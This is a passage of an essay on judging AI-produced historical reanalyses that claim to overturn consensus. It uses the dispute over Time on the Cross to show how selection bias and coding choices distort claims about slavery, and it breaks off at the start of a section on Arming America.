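# Judging AI reanalyses that claim to overturn consensus: lessons from quantitative history

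## Cliometrics, Time on the Cross and the AI reanalysis

Cliometrics is the study of history using explicit economic theory and statistics. To find out whether slavery was profitable, a cliometrician estimates what a planter spent on land, food and enslaved people, estimates what the cotton brought in, and calculates a rate of return. An earlier historian would more likely have read the planter's letters. Stanley Reiter, a mathematical economist, coined the name half-jokingly in 1960 by joining Clio, the muse of history, to the end of "econometrics", according to the Cliometric Society's *What is Cliometrics*.

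*Time on the Cross* (1974), a book about American slavery by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, is the best-known and most disputed work in cliometrics. Fogel and Engerman claimed that years of quantitative research had overturned much of what historians believed about slavery. They had computers, census returns for thousands of farms and price records for tens of thousands of enslaved people. AI systems can now produce similar claims in hours. The dispute over the book lasted for years and most of it is still in print, so it is a good worked example for anyone deciding how to treat such a claim.

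### The economics of slavery before cliometrics

For half a century the dominant account came from the historian Ulrich Bonnell Phillips. Phillips (1905), in *The Economic Cost of Slaveholding in the Cotton Belt*, argued mainly from the prices of slaves. After the African slave trade closed, supply was limited, and planters bid up prices until slaves cost more than their labour was worth. An employer of free workers could pay wages as the work was done and keep the rest of his capital for other uses, but a planter had to put everything he owned or could borrow into slaves and land before the first crop. When cotton did well, he spent the profits on more slaves rather than on tools or better soil, which pushed slave prices up again. When it did badly, he could not sell because his neighbours were in the same trouble, and he could not easily switch crops with a workforce that knew only cotton.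 Phillips concluded that slaveholding was "essentially burdensome" and that the last generation of planters, distracted by the fight over abolition, could not see it.

Some of this is ordinary economics, whether right or wrong, and some of it is racism. Phillips described black labourers as "inefficient in spite of discipline" and treated this as a fixed fact about them. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, points out that slave prices were the only quantitative evidence in the article, and that the belief in black incompetence came from prejudice. Phillips went further in a later book, *American Negro Slavery* (1918), which described plantations as schools for an "inert and backward people".

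Phillips also used the claim that slavery lost money to defend planters morally, as Fogel and Engerman explain in a long appendix on earlier historians. Abolitionists had used the same claim to show that slaveholders were failures as well as brutes. Phillips argued that if slavery did not pay, planters must have kept it up for some reason other than greed. The reason he offered was racial control, which he said they provided to the nation at their own expense. Charles Ramsdell added in 1929 that slavery would have died out on its own within about a generation, which would make the Civil War a needless tragedy.

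Lewis Gray in 1933 and Kenneth Stampp in 1956 had both concluded that slavery was profitable, and in 1957 Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, in what Sutch calls the first self-conscious piece of cliometrics, calculated that it had paid about as well as other investments. The traditional view was therefore hard to define by the time Fogel and Engerman set out to overturn it. They summarized it as five propositions: slavery was generally a bad investment; it was dying; its farming was inefficient; it held back the southern economy; and it kept enslaved people in extremely harsh material conditions. Phillips, the view's most influential exponent, had accepted the first four and rejected the last, so the "traditional interpretation" was a composite that he did not fully hold. Weiss, an economist who reviewed the debate for the Economic History Association, notes that scholars also argued about this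 characterization.

### What Fogel and Engerman claimed

Near the start of the book stand ten "principal corrections" to the traditional account. In shortened form, Fogel and Engerman claimed that:

1. Planters were not irrational to keep slavery going. Buying a slave was generally a highly profitable investment.
2. The system was not dying on the eve of the Civil War, and economic forces alone would not soon have ended it.
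3. Slaveholders in the 1850s were increasingly optimistic about its future.
4. Southern slave agriculture was 35 per cent more efficient than northern family farming.
5. The typical enslaved field hand worked harder and more efficiently than his white counterpart.
6. Slavery was compatible with industry, and demand for enslaved workers was rising faster in cities than in the countryside.
7. It was a myth that slave-breeding, sexual exploitation and promiscuity had destroyed the black family. Planters had an economic interest in stable families, and most encouraged them.
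8. The material conditions of enslaved people compared favourably with those of free industrial workers.
9. Owners took a much smaller share of what enslaved people produced than historians had presumed. Over a lifetime, a typical field hand received about 90 per cent of the income he produced.
10. Between 1840 and 1860 income per head grew faster in the South than in the rest of the country.

Several of these points were not new. Weiss traces those about profitability, slavery's prospects and the cities to other researchers, and credits the book mainly with bringing them to the public. The claims about efficient plantations, stable families and decent material conditions shocked readers, and the explanation that tied them together shocked them most. According to Fogel and Engerman, planters got hard work chiefly through cash and other rewards, and relied on the whip much less than historians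 had supposed. They described planters as businessmen who strove to use force "not cruelly, but optimally". Weiss suggests that the finding that slave farms were more efficient than free ones might have interested only specialists in production functions if it had not been central to a new account of how slavery worked.

With *Time on the Cross*, Fogel and Engerman wanted to destroy the idea that black Americans had been "without culture, without achievement, and without development", not to defend slavery. They thought this idea came from the old economic account, which portrayed enslaved workers as lazy and incompetent. They saw that consensus as racist and believed it had survived because nobody had done the measuring.

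*Time on the Cross* presented its argument and its evidence in separate volumes. The first, *The Economics of American Negro Slavery*, was for the general reader and had no footnotes. The second, *Evidence and Methods*, held all the source references, equations and technical notes. The publisher said the division was for the convenience of general readers and students, but it made the book's claims harder to check. Weiss cites five pages in the first volume on the shrinking slave population of the cities. The supporting note in the second volume is two sentences long and refers to research by Claudia Goldin and to another note. Sutch judged that only a reader trained in economic theory, statistical inference and cliometrics could reliably connect the two volumes.

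Sutch was one of the main critics of *Time on the Cross*, so he is not a neutral witness. He describes historians fighting cliometricians and cliometricians fighting each other. Herbert Gutman, a historian, published *Slavery and the Numbers Game* in 1975, a book-length attack whose subjects included whipping, the work ethic and the family. The same year Thomas Haskell, a historian at Rice University, took the dispute to general readers in the *New York Review of Books*, where, as The Harvard Crimson reported, he called *Time on the Cross* "possibly not even worth further attention by serious scholars". The economists Paul David, Richard Sutch, Peter Temin and Gavin Wright joined Gutman to write *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976), for which the five tried to reproduce every important calculation and check every significant citation. The economists had a stake in cliometrics, and Weiss thinks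 this made them harsher, because they wanted any wrong conclusions to be blamed on Fogel and Engerman rather than on the method.

### From the 1974 book to the AI agent

*Time on the Cross* was a reanalysis, a new analysis of existing sources or data on a question that people had already studied. Many reanalyses confirm the old answer or adjust it slightly. A reversal claim is a reanalysis that finds the consensus, the answer most specialists accept at the time, to be wrong. In an AI reanalysis, an AI system does most of the work, from reading the sources to drafting the result. The overseer is the person who then decides whether to accept the finding, publish it or act on it. The overseer may be a researcher, an editor, a funder or an official, and need not be an expert in the field.

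An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, search the web, and write and run code, then check the results and try again. By late 2026, agents could do most of the work that Fogel and Engerman needed research assistants for.

AI models can read old documents. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading nineteenth-century prison logbooks from Havana with an AI model. The model reads the notarial handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but it tends to leave things out without indicating it. AI models can also write the software that does the reading. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) digitised two editions of a register of American physicians, about 290,000 entries in all. A script using rules written by coding agents recovered about 97 per cent of the records that human typists had produced from the same pages.

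AI tools can turn text into data. In Active History's *Can You Read Two Million Pages?* (2026), Jacob Polay reports using 20,000 early modern documents to build a network for a master's thesis, with 218,000 people, places and other entities and 692,000 relationships among them. *Chronos* (2026) introduces a system in which a historian gives instructions in ordinary language and an agent builds a structured dataset from scanned pages. The workflow in *AI Historian* (2026) assembles scattered clues about when people did things into a chronology, and links each entry to the original sentence. Running it on 25 collections of texts took 205 hours of computing.

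Agents can check sources, too. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, had OpenAI's newest model check an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 page images. The model used the arithmetic of the accounts, in pounds, shillings and pence, to find misread figures, and finished within hours. It also identified the anonymous artist of an 1808 sketchbook. Agents can also run statistical analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 agents the same ten years of stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. Each agent chose its own measures and methods, wrote up its results and received written reviews from other AI systems.

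Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, thinks AI systems do best on historical questions where experts have already identified the problem, all the data are online, and somebody can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Breaking a cipher fits this description, as does finding the French alchemical text from which Isaac Newton freely translated a passage into Latin, which Breen did with GPT-6 Astra. Whether rewards or whips made people work on a Louisiana plantation does not meet these conditions, but an agent can still analyze the data and report an answer.

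### The stages of a reversal claim

A claim to overturn a historical consensus goes through roughly the same stages whether a person or an AI produces it, and it can fail at any of them.

A cliometric study begins with a sample, the available records for some of the people and years its claim covers. Fogel and Engerman list the samples available to cliometricians in a table. These include 5,229 farms in eleven southern states from the 1860 census, about 80,000 enslaved people in the probate records of 54 counties, some 5,000 slave sales recorded in New Orleans, and the papers of 30 plantations.

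The next step is coding, which turns a source into categories and counts. A clerk's line about a person in an estate inventory becomes an age, a sex, a skill, a handicap and a price. Better transcription does not remove this step. As Polay observes in Active History's *Stop Choosing Tools. Start Building Them* (2026), a transcribed archive is still prose until somebody identifies and tags the people, places and organisations in it.

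One source rarely contains all the information needed, so the analyst has to do record linkage, which means deciding which entries in different sources refer to the same person or farm. The 1860 census listed crops, free residents and enslaved people on separate schedules, and researchers linked the three using the name of the farm's operator, which appeared on all of them.

The analyst then needs a measure, a number that stands in for what the claim is about. For "efficiency," the measure is output divided by some combination of inputs, and for "material conditions," it is food per person or people per house.

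Readers seldom see how many specifications an analyst tried. A specification is one complete set of choices about sample, variables and statistical model. A table that reports two specifications looks the same whether the analyst tried only those two or forty.

The last step is interpretation, which turns an estimate into a claim about the past. If large plantations had a higher ratio of output to inputs, it takes more evidence than that ratio to show that the people on them worked hard because their owners rewarded them, since that is a claim about motives. Fogel and Engerman acknowledged a gap of this sort. They wrote that their main text relied in places on plausible assumptions they could not verify, and that they were "forced into speculation" where hard evidence ran out.

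### What is new for the overseer

Very little in that list is specific to AI. Biased samples, bad links and overconfident prose are all older than the computer, and the worry that people will defer to a machine is also old. A reviewer of *Time on the Cross*, in American Heritage's *Reading, Writing, and History*, joked that once the figures had gone through the computer, whatever came out "must be hard fact".

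AI reanalyses may differ in kind from *Time on the Cross* in how easily others can trace the way a result was reached. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra broke a German army message from July 1941 that had resisted decipherment. Breen quotes Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptology who was still going through the model's logs to see how it had done so. Weierud could confirm that the archival file references in the model's account were correct, but not where the model had found the files. *Evidence and Methods* was hard to read, but its authors spent years answering questions about it in print. However, some of the new AI systems record every intermediate step, which no scholar did in 1974, so their work could prove either easier or harder to trace.

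The change in speed and volume is much plainer. Fogel and Engerman drew on almost fifteen years of their own and other people's work. Five scholars took until 1976 to check the book, long after newspapers and magazines had told the public about it. The *New York Times* ran a very favourable review in April 1974. Checking was slow even with only one book to check and everyone in the field wanting to do it. An agent can finish a reanalysis in an afternoon, and a person with a modest budget can run a hundred agents. Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, says human historians can't keep pace with agents that do years of work in minutes. An overseer with a week to check thirty reversal claims won't be able to reproduce every important calculation in each, and has to choose which stage of which claim to look at first.

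## Which people and years the surviving records represent

For an overseer short of time, the sample is often the best stage to check first. An analyst can correct a wrong formula and rerun the analysis in minutes, but rerunning it will not add people who never entered the records. Their absence causes selection bias when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases the claim is about. This bias is easy to miss because the dataset has no blank entries for the missing people.

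### From an event to a row of data

Researchers today can count a trader's sale of an enslaved man in 1835 only if someone at the time had a reason to record it, such as a tax, a debt or a law about title. An owner who moved to Mississippi with everyone he owned sold nobody, so his move produced no bill of sale. A recorded sale's paperwork then had to survive fire, damp and careless clerks. An archive or a researcher had to copy or scan it, which costs money, and they usually start with collections that many people want to use. Finally, the researcher had to keep the entry, and researchers routinely drop entries that lack a price or an age.

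Lost records bias an average when a record's chance of surviving each step is related to what the researcher wants to measure. If a fire burns a random quarter of a city's notarial volumes, the average price calculated from the rest will be less precise but not systematically wrong. A fire in the office of the notary who handled most of the estate sales may make the average wrong, even if it destroys far fewer volumes.

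### The New Orleans slave sales

New Orleans was the centre of the southern slave trade, and its records are unusually good. Louisiana law followed French tradition in treating enslaved people as real estate, so a notary had to record nearly every sale. Calomiris and Pritchett (2008) report in *Preserving Slave Families for Profit* that office fires destroyed some of these records and that an unknown number of others seem to have gone missing. A second city office kept short summaries of sales after 1827. These summaries appear to be complete, but Calomiris and Pritchett knew of no researcher who had made full use of them.

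Fogel and Engerman's team sampled the surviving bills of sale, drawing either 2.5 or 5 per cent from each year, according to the description that accompanies the data (Fogel and Engerman 2008, *New Orleans Slave Sale Sample, 1804-1862*). For 1830 the rate should have been 5 per cent, and the sample has 96 transactions covering 164 people. Pritchett and Smith (2013), in *Sequential Sales as a Test of Adverse Selection*, returned to the archive and collected every surviving market sale from that year, which gave them 2,834 transactions covering 6,174 people. The 96 transactions were therefore about 3.4 per cent of the total. Multiplying the 164 people by twenty would give an estimate of 3,280 people sold that year, little more than half the number in the surviving records.

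The full sample has more than 5,700 invoices. Sutch reports a breakdown published by the economist Laurence Kotlikoff in 1979, in which 77 per cent of the invoices were for single individuals, 94 invoices were for a mother with one or more children, and only 40 invoices were for a husband and wife together, 22 of them with a child. The share of people who were sold alone is lower than 77 per cent, because the other invoices each cover at least two people. For every 100 invoices, 77 cover one person each and the other 23 cover at least 46 people, so at most 77 people in 123, or 63 per cent, were sold alone.

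### Who reached the New Orleans market

Traders shipped a disproportionate number of high-priced enslaved people, because moving a person by sea cost roughly the same whatever price he or she would fetch. Suppose, for illustration, that the passage cost 50 dollars and a trader could buy one person in Baltimore for 200 dollars and another for 800. The second person cost four times as much as the first in Baltimore, but only 3.4 times as much with the passage included. Buyers in New Orleans therefore had a reason to choose relatively more high-priced people, and traders had a reason to bring them. Sutch notes that the people they brought were mostly between 10 and 30 years old.

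Buyers also shaped the market, because many could not get credit for a whole family or had no work for one. From 1806, Louisiana banned the sale of children under ten apart from their mothers unless they were orphans, and in 1829 it added stiff penalties for sellers who falsely called a child an orphan. Calomiris and Pritchett found that lone sales of children under ten became significantly rarer after 1829, while lone sales of older children did not. In their data, children under ten make up 3 per cent of the people sold alone and nearly 29 per cent of those sold in groups.

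Another Louisiana law, in force from 1829 to 1831, required a certificate of good character for people brought in from other states. Pritchett and Smith chose 1830 because of this law. The certificates let them identify 49.9 per cent of the people sold that year as imported. Fogel and Engerman had estimated that about a quarter of the people sold in New Orleans came from the exporting states. Even 49.9 per cent may be too low, because a person imported by a trader and later resold by the buyer appears as local in the second sale.

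Jonathan Pritchett and several colleagues looked for direct evidence of selection in another source, the lists of enslaved people that Congress required coastal ships to file to stop smuggling from abroad. These lists gave heights. In *A Peculiar Sample*, Pritchett and Freudenberger (1992) found that traders picked taller people for New Orleans. The effect was small for adults but not for children. To decide which shippers were traders, Pritchett and Freudenberger searched about 80 volumes of city records for people who had sold slaves in New Orleans in the same year.

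Calomiris and Pritchett used the same lists to compare children who travelled with their mothers and children who travelled alone. The lists did not give family ties, so the researchers inferred them from the order of the names, treating a child listed straight after a woman 15 to 44 years older as probably hers. By this rule, 74 per cent of the children aged 4 to 13 on traders' ships had no mother aboard. Those with a mother aboard were 1.6 to 1.8 inches shorter than lone children of the same age and sex. The difference disappeared on ships that did not belong to traders, which is good evidence that the traders' choices caused it, rather than something about travelling with a mother. Among younger children, even those who came with their mothers on traders' ships were taller than children on the other ships.

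Owners may also have sold off people with faults that buyers could not see, which economists call adverse selection. An executor settling an estate has much less choice about whom to sell, so under adverse selection people from estates should have fetched more than people whose owners had chosen to sell them. Pritchett and Chamberlain (1993), in *Selection in the Market for Slaves*, compared estate sales with other local sales and found no difference in price. Pritchett and Smith later followed 568 people through two successive sales and also found little sign of adverse selection. The sales data therefore seem to overrepresent fit young people, with little offsetting bias from hidden faults.

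Researchers still disagree about the size of the height bias. In *Trader Selectivity and Measured Catch-Up Growth of American Slaves*, Steckel and Ziebarth (2016) used every slave manifest available at the National Archives. They concluded that the bias was negligible compared with the roughly four inches of "catch-up growth" that enslaved people, very short as children, gained as they grew older. *A Peculiar Sample*, a reply by Pritchett and Freudenberger (2016), argued that Steckel and Ziebarth had misclassified shippers and counted too few as traders. If some traders are counted as non-traders, the two groups look more alike than they were, and the estimated bias moves closer to zero. Adding more manifests doesn't prevent this error, because the shipper on each one must also be classified.

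### What the sales could show about families

Fogel and Engerman claimed in *Time on the Cross* that most slave sales were of whole families or of individuals old enough to have left home anyway. The New Orleans invoices give very little support to the claim about families, since couples account for only 0.7 per cent of the sales. The claim about individuals is much harder to check, because the invoice for a woman of 22 gives her age but not whether she had a husband in Maryland or a child whom the trader had declined to buy. Most women aged 20 to 24 were sold without children. Fogel and Engerman took this as evidence that traders preferred single women, while the historian Michael Tadman took it as evidence that traders broke up families on a large scale. Calomiris and Pritchett point out that the two sides applied different assumptions to the same data.

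Sale prices seemed to offer a way to test the claim in *Time on the Cross* that stable families made people more valuable to owners. If the claim were right, a family should have sold for more than its members would have fetched separately, but families mostly sold for less. For people sold in the same group as a relative, Calomiris and Pritchett put the discount at about 40 per cent of a child's value and about three-quarters of an older person's. They argue that traders kept relatives together mainly when one of them was weak or old and would be worth more with someone to look after them. On this account, the discount reflects who was in the family groups, and the market did put some value on family care. If buyers had simply been indifferent to family ties, a trader could have made a large profit by splitting up every group before the sale, yet some traders did not. Groups with both parents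 and a child showed no discount overall, but there were only 12 of them.

The invoices cannot be used to calculate the chance that an enslaved family would be broken up, because that also requires a count of the families nobody sold. Sutch came closer by using the census. He compared each state's enslaved population in 1850 with the survivors in 1860, by age group, to estimate how many people had been taken out of the state. Combining this with Tadman's estimate that traders handled 60 to 70 per cent of such moves, he calculated that an enslaved teenager in Maryland in 1850 had a 12 to 16 per cent chance of being sold to a trader within the decade, compared with 11 to 14 per cent in Virginia.

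Historians can also look for a source that recorded the missing fact. Logan and Pritchett (2018), in *On the marital status of U. S. slaves*, used the admission records of a New Orleans hospital, which listed whether patients were married. Marriage rates were fairly high among enslaved patients overall and significantly lower among those whom traders owned. Logan and Pritchett attribute the gap partly to the mix of people traders bought and partly to marriages that the trade had broken. Hospital patients are also a selected group, but they were selected differently from the people traders held for sale.

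### A designed sample and the farms dropped from it

Much of the evidence in *Time on the Cross* came from records that happened to survive, including the single plantation diary behind its figure for whippings. The Parker-Gallman sample, by contrast, was designed. The economic historians William Parker and Robert Gallman drew 5,229 farms in the cotton-growing South from the 1860 census, which was meant to cover every farm. They wanted to find out whether cotton plantations grew their own food, but researchers have since used the sample for many other questions. Parker called it "the best-selected, most comprehensive, and most carefully processed body of statistical evidence" that historians had ever used. In a designed sample like this, a farm's chance of selection depends on a rule the researchers know, rather than on whether someone sold it, sued over it or wrote about it. However, the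 design covers only farms, not years, and all the crop figures come from 1859, which was an exceptional year for cotton.

The sample let researchers see patterns that the published totals had hidden. In the printed census, there was almost exactly one enslaved woman for every enslaved man aged 15 to 39, both in the states that exported people and in those that imported them. Sutch looked at individual farms in the sample, left out those with no women, and found 1.3 women per man in the exporting states and 1.2 in the importing ones. He used these ratios to argue that some owners deliberately kept more women in order to have more children to sell or keep. Part of the increase comes from the exclusion, because dropping farms with no women removes only men. Sutch left those farms out because they provide little evidence about births, but his ratios therefore describe only farms with women, not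 the whole countryside.

Fogel and Engerman also dropped farms from the sample when they measured efficiency, and the details did not come out until 1992. They left out farms with no male slaves or with "unusual sex ratios", and farms that did not grow enough grain for themselves. Sutch says that they explained neither choice and that nearly all the farms removed had between 1 and 15 slaves. He says the deletions probably distorted the measured productivity of that group, which Fogel and Engerman went on to compare with that of larger plantations.

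An invented example shows how excluding farms can change a comparison. Suppose there are ten small farms. Seven grow their own grain and score 100 on a productivity index, while three buy their grain, plant more cotton and score 130. The average is 109. If the large plantations score 115, they lead by 6 points. Dropping the three farms that buy grain lowers the small-farm average to 100 and widens the lead to 15, though nothing has changed on any farm. If those three were struggling farms that scored 70, the average would have been 91, and dropping them would have cut the lead from 24 points to 15. The exclusion rule alone doesn't show which of these happened. Finding out requires putting the farms back and rerunning the comparison, which is very little work for an AI agent.

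### The dispute over shrinking heights

Selection can also create or hide a trend if the kind of person who gets into the records changes over time. Average height is a common measure of childhood health, and in the nineteenth-century United States it appeared to fall while incomes rose. Economic historians call this the antebellum puzzle and have found similar falls in some other industrialising countries. The usual explanation is that cities, disease and more expensive food made children less healthy.

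Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz challenged the finding that average heights fell during industrialization in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017). Many of the recorded heights came from groups such as volunteer soldiers and prisoners. Men weigh enlisting against their other options, and taller men tend to have better ones because they are on average healthier and better paid. When civilian wages rise, more tall men stay out of the army, so the average recruit gets shorter even if the average man does not. Economic growth alone could therefore produce the apparent decline. Bodenhorn and colleagues found the decline mainly in samples where this kind of selection occurred.

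Bodenhorn and colleagues also proposed a test for selection. Adults have stopped growing, so among men born in the same year, the year they enlisted should make no difference to their height. If those who joined in one year are taller than those who joined in another, the mix of recruits must have changed. They ran the test on several well-known samples and found strong signs of selection. The test can detect bias without correcting it, so it left open whether Americans had really become shorter.

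In a 2019 reply, John Komlos and Brian A'Hearn argued that the decline was real because it fitted other evidence on diet and mortality. Zimran addressed selection more directly in *Sample Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, linking military records to the census and using a statistical model to adjust for who had enlisted. After the adjustment, average height still fell, by 0.64 inches between men born in 1832 and men born in 1860, but the trend followed a different path. The challengers were right that selection had distorted the record, but they had not shown that the decline was an illusion, and Zimran's evidence indicates that it was real. Such models depend on assumptions about why men enlisted, so the 0.64-inch estimate is less certain than a plain average would be.

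### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that gives the size of this kind of error exactly. It applies to any average taken from part of a population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average among recorded cases minus the average for the whole population. The fraction of the population that was recorded is f, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies from person to person. The correlation between being recorded and the outcome is ρ. If the outcome is height, for example, ρ is positive when tall people are more likely to be recorded and close to zero when height makes no difference.

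The formula is an identity, so it holds for every dataset without any assumptions. Each person gets a 1 if recorded and a 0 if not. The gap between the recorded average and the true average equals the covariance between this number and the outcome, divided by f, the fraction of people recorded. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f) / f).

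In an invented example, f and ρ are both 0.05, so one person in twenty is in the records and the correlation is too weak to see on a graph. Then (1 − f) / f is 19, its square root is about 4.36, and the error is 0.05 × 4.36, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The average of a simple random sample of m people has a typical error of 1/√m standard deviations, which equals 0.22 when m is about 21. These records therefore estimate the average about as accurately as 21 people chosen at random.

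This calculation does not use the number of records. A dataset of 50,000 records from a population of a million is about as informative as 21 random cases, and so is a dataset of five million from a population of a hundred million. The larger dataset is arguably more dangerous, because the usual margin of error shrinks as the number of records grows. Even with 50,000 records, the standard error is about 0.0045 standard deviations, so an analyst who treated the data as a random sample would report a very precise answer that was nearly fifty standard errors from the truth.

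The same selection bias can create a false trend. For example, f could stay at 0.05 while ρ drifts from +0.02 to −0.02 over thirty years, as tall men slowly stop enlisting. If the standard deviation of height is 2.5 inches, average recorded height would then fall by about 0.44 inches while real height stayed the same. That drop is about two-thirds of the decline Zimran found after adjusting for selection.

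The identity is hard to use because nobody can work out ρ from the recorded cases alone. Pritchett's colleagues needed estate sales and ships that did not belong to traders, and Zimran needed the census. Comparing two groups within a dataset can be safer than using an average, because a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out in the difference. Researchers still have to show that the bias does affect both equally.

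### What an AI agent can reach

An AI agent working from a computer can read only what someone has already scanned, which is another filter on the evidence. The same filter affected historians before agents existed. The historian Ian Milligan counted newspaper citations in Canadian history dissertations for *Illusionary Order* (2013). In 1998 the dissertations cited the *Toronto Star* 74 times. In 2010, after the paper had gone online as a searchable database, they cited it 753 times, in almost the same number of dissertations. A historian can still visit an archive to read unscanned records, while an agent has to ask a person to do it.

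Meng's identity helps in deciding which filter to worry about. With f = 0.97, roughly the coverage of the coding agents' script for the American physicians' directory, and the same correlation of 0.05, the missing 3 per cent shift an average by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. If only one in twenty of the relevant documents is online, the same correlation shifts the average about 25 times as far. An overseer who proofreads the transcription may therefore be checking the wrong step. Silent omissions like those Sanjurjo saw in the Havana prison logbooks are harder to judge, because f is unknown without a second reading.

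Running more agents does not correct for a selective sample. The New Orleans sample has been a standard file for decades, and an agent asked about slave prices can download it in seconds, while the far more complete records for 1830 took months of work in the notarial archive to collect. A hundred agents could analyse the file in different ways and agree on the price of a ten-year-old, but they would all be describing the taller children whom traders had chosen to ship.

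## How sources are turned into counts

Even a complete archive has to be coded before anyone can count what is in it. In October 1838 the Louisiana planter Bennet Barrow noted in his diary that he had "Whipped 8 or 10 for weight today". Watkins's *The Diary of Bennet H. Barrow, Louisiana Slaveowner* reprints the entry from Herbert Gutman's attack on *Time on the Cross*. A researcher who wants to know how often Barrow whipped people has to enter it as eight, as ten or as one event. Another reader cannot restore a missing record but can often catch a coding error by going back to the same page, if the first reader noted which page it was.

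### The whippings in Barrow's diary

Fogel and Engerman took their figure for whippings from this diary. They counted 160 whippings over two years, 1840 and 1841. They put the number of enslaved people on the plantation at about 200, of whom about 120 were in the labour force, and divided:

160 ÷ 120 ÷ 2 = 0.67

They reported this as 0.7 whippings per hand per year, and added that about half the hands had escaped whipping altogether.

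The figure of 200 came from an inventory of Barrow's estate made when he died in 1854, more than a decade after the whippings. The historian William Scarborough found in the 1840 census that Barrow had owned 129 people. In a San José State University summary of Gutman's critique, the average is recalculated assuming the same share of field hands as in Fogel and Engerman's figures. Sixty per cent of 129 is about 77 hands, and 160 ÷ 77.4 ÷ 2 = 1.03 whippings per hand per year. The correction raises the rate by 55 per cent.

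Later accounts of the correction disagree. Minding the Campus' *Slavery Revisited* (2024) gives the critics' rate as 1.1 whippings per hand per year, probably because the punishment record covers slightly less than two years. Macmillan's textbook *Making Historical Arguments* puts the record at 23 months, and 160 whippings of 77 hands over 23 months is 1.08 per hand per year.

The sources disagree much more about how many people Barrow never whipped. The San José summary says he whipped 110 different people, which left 90 of the supposed 200. It says the census lowers that 90 to 10, but 129 minus 110 is 19. Macmillan says he whipped 60 of his 77 field workers, which leaves 17. The 110 and the 60 are very hard to reconcile, because together they would mean that Barrow whipped 50 of the 52 people who did not work in the fields, a group that must have included babies. Sixty also fits *Time on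 the Cross*, in which half of 120 hands were never whipped. If 60 is right, the share of hands who escaped whipping falls from a half to 22 per cent once the census figure replaces the estate inventory. The wrong population therefore distorted this claim more than it distorted the average, though people usually argue about the average.

Anyone who accepts the census figure would agree that using a population from 1854 for whippings in 1840 was an error, whereas reporting the average per hand was a choice. Gutman preferred to divide the days by the whippings: 730 ÷ 160 = 4.56, so Barrow had somebody whipped every four and a half days on average. He had a man whipped every 7.3 days and a woman every 12.2 days, which implies about 100 whippings of men and 60 of women. This calculation doesn't use the plantation's population, so the mistake about the population cannot affect it.

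An average of one whipping a year measures how often a typical worker was whipped, while one whipping every four and a half days measures how often people on the plantation saw or heard of one. Fogel and Engerman used their number to argue that planters relied on rewards more than on force. Gutman (1975, reissued in 2003), in *Slavery and the Numbers Game*, argued that people worked because the threat of violence was always present. A threat also works on people who only watch, so Gutman's statistic is more relevant to the dispute. But it is a poor way to compare planters, because it rises with the size of the plantation. If an owner had ten times as many people and treated each of them exactly as Barrow did, somebody would have been whipped every eleven hours.

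Fogel and Engerman knew that they sometimes had to choose which true statement to emphasize. In a technical note on the ages of mothers, they explained why they stressed how many women had their first child after turning 20, although some readers might prefer to stress the 40 per cent who had theirs earlier. "Obviously, both statements are true," they wrote. General readers of the first volume did not see that note.

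### What counts as a whipping

Both statistics start from the number 160, which depends on what the counter treated as a whipping and which years the count covered. In January 1839 Barrow "Whipped every hand in the field". That October he whipped every cotton picker because the cotton had too much rubbish in it. If about 77 people were in the field each time, those two days add about 154 whippings, nearly as many as the total for 1840 and 1841. Starting the count a year earlier would have produced a very different rate, and so would counting a general whipping as a single event.

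A count of whippings also leaves out everything else Barrow did to people. The diary extracts describe him chaining them, locking them in a jail he had built, putting them on show in a red flannel cap and setting dogs on them. In August 1841 he whipped a man called Ginney Jerry and threatened to shoot him if he dodged work again. The next morning he shot Jerry in the thigh as he tried to get away. A table of whippings would include the whipping but not the shooting. "Whippings per hand per year" is a reasonable name for what Fogel and Engerman calculated, but a reader could easily take it as a measure of violence.

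The historian David Rothman raised two further doubts in a review, *Slavery in a New Light*. An owner's diary may omit whippings that drivers gave when he was not there. Barrow was also an unusual planter, with strong views about management, and his written rules for the plantation included never employing an overseer. Fogel and Engerman conceded in a note that "an adequate social history of whipping remains to be written", but they gave the 0.7 figure in the main text without that warning.

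### The Nashville brothels

Part of Fogel and Engerman's evidence against widespread sexual exploitation came from data on prostitutes in Nashville, Tennessee. The historian David Kaser had found 207 women listed as prostitutes in the city's 1860 census, nine of them of mixed race and the rest white. *Time on the Cross* reported that only 4.3 per cent of the city's prostitutes were black, compared with a fifth of its population, and that none of the prostitutes were slaves. Fogel and Engerman inferred that white men who paid for sex strongly preferred white women.

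The census could not have shown an enslaved prostitute, because only the schedule for free people had a column for occupation. On the schedule for enslaved people, enumerators usually left out names and listed each person's age, sex and colour under the owner's name. The census count of enslaved prostitutes in Nashville would therefore have been zero however many there were.

The comparison with the city's population fails for the same reason. The "fifth" includes enslaved people, while the 4.3 per cent could include only free people. Free black people made up about 5 per cent of Nashville's free population, so free black women appear among the listed prostitutes at roughly the rate expected if race had made no difference.

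Fogel and Engerman explained the zero with a supply-and-demand diagram. They supposed that some free women would accept less money as prostitutes than they could earn in other unskilled work, because something about the life compensated them. This would push the money wage for prostitution below the ordinary wage, so an owner who cared only about income would put an enslaved woman to other, better-paid work. Fogel and Engerman added that taxes or legal barriers might have had the same effect, and that their basic point was that some "wedge" separated the two groups. The reasoning is valid economics, but nobody had observed the zero it was meant to explain.

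A language model can produce an explanation like this for any number, and the explanation will often sound sensible. When a claim depends on a zero, an overseer can check whether the original form had a place to record a one.

### Guns in probate inventories

*Arming America* (2000), by the Emory University historian Michael Bellesiles, is the best-known recent case of a reversal claim failing at the coding stage. Bellesiles argued that guns were rare in America before the middle of the nineteenth century, so the country's gun culture was much younger than people thought. The claim mattered to lawyers and politicians arguing over the right to bear arms. In 2001 the book won the Bancroft Prize, one of the highest awards for books on American history.

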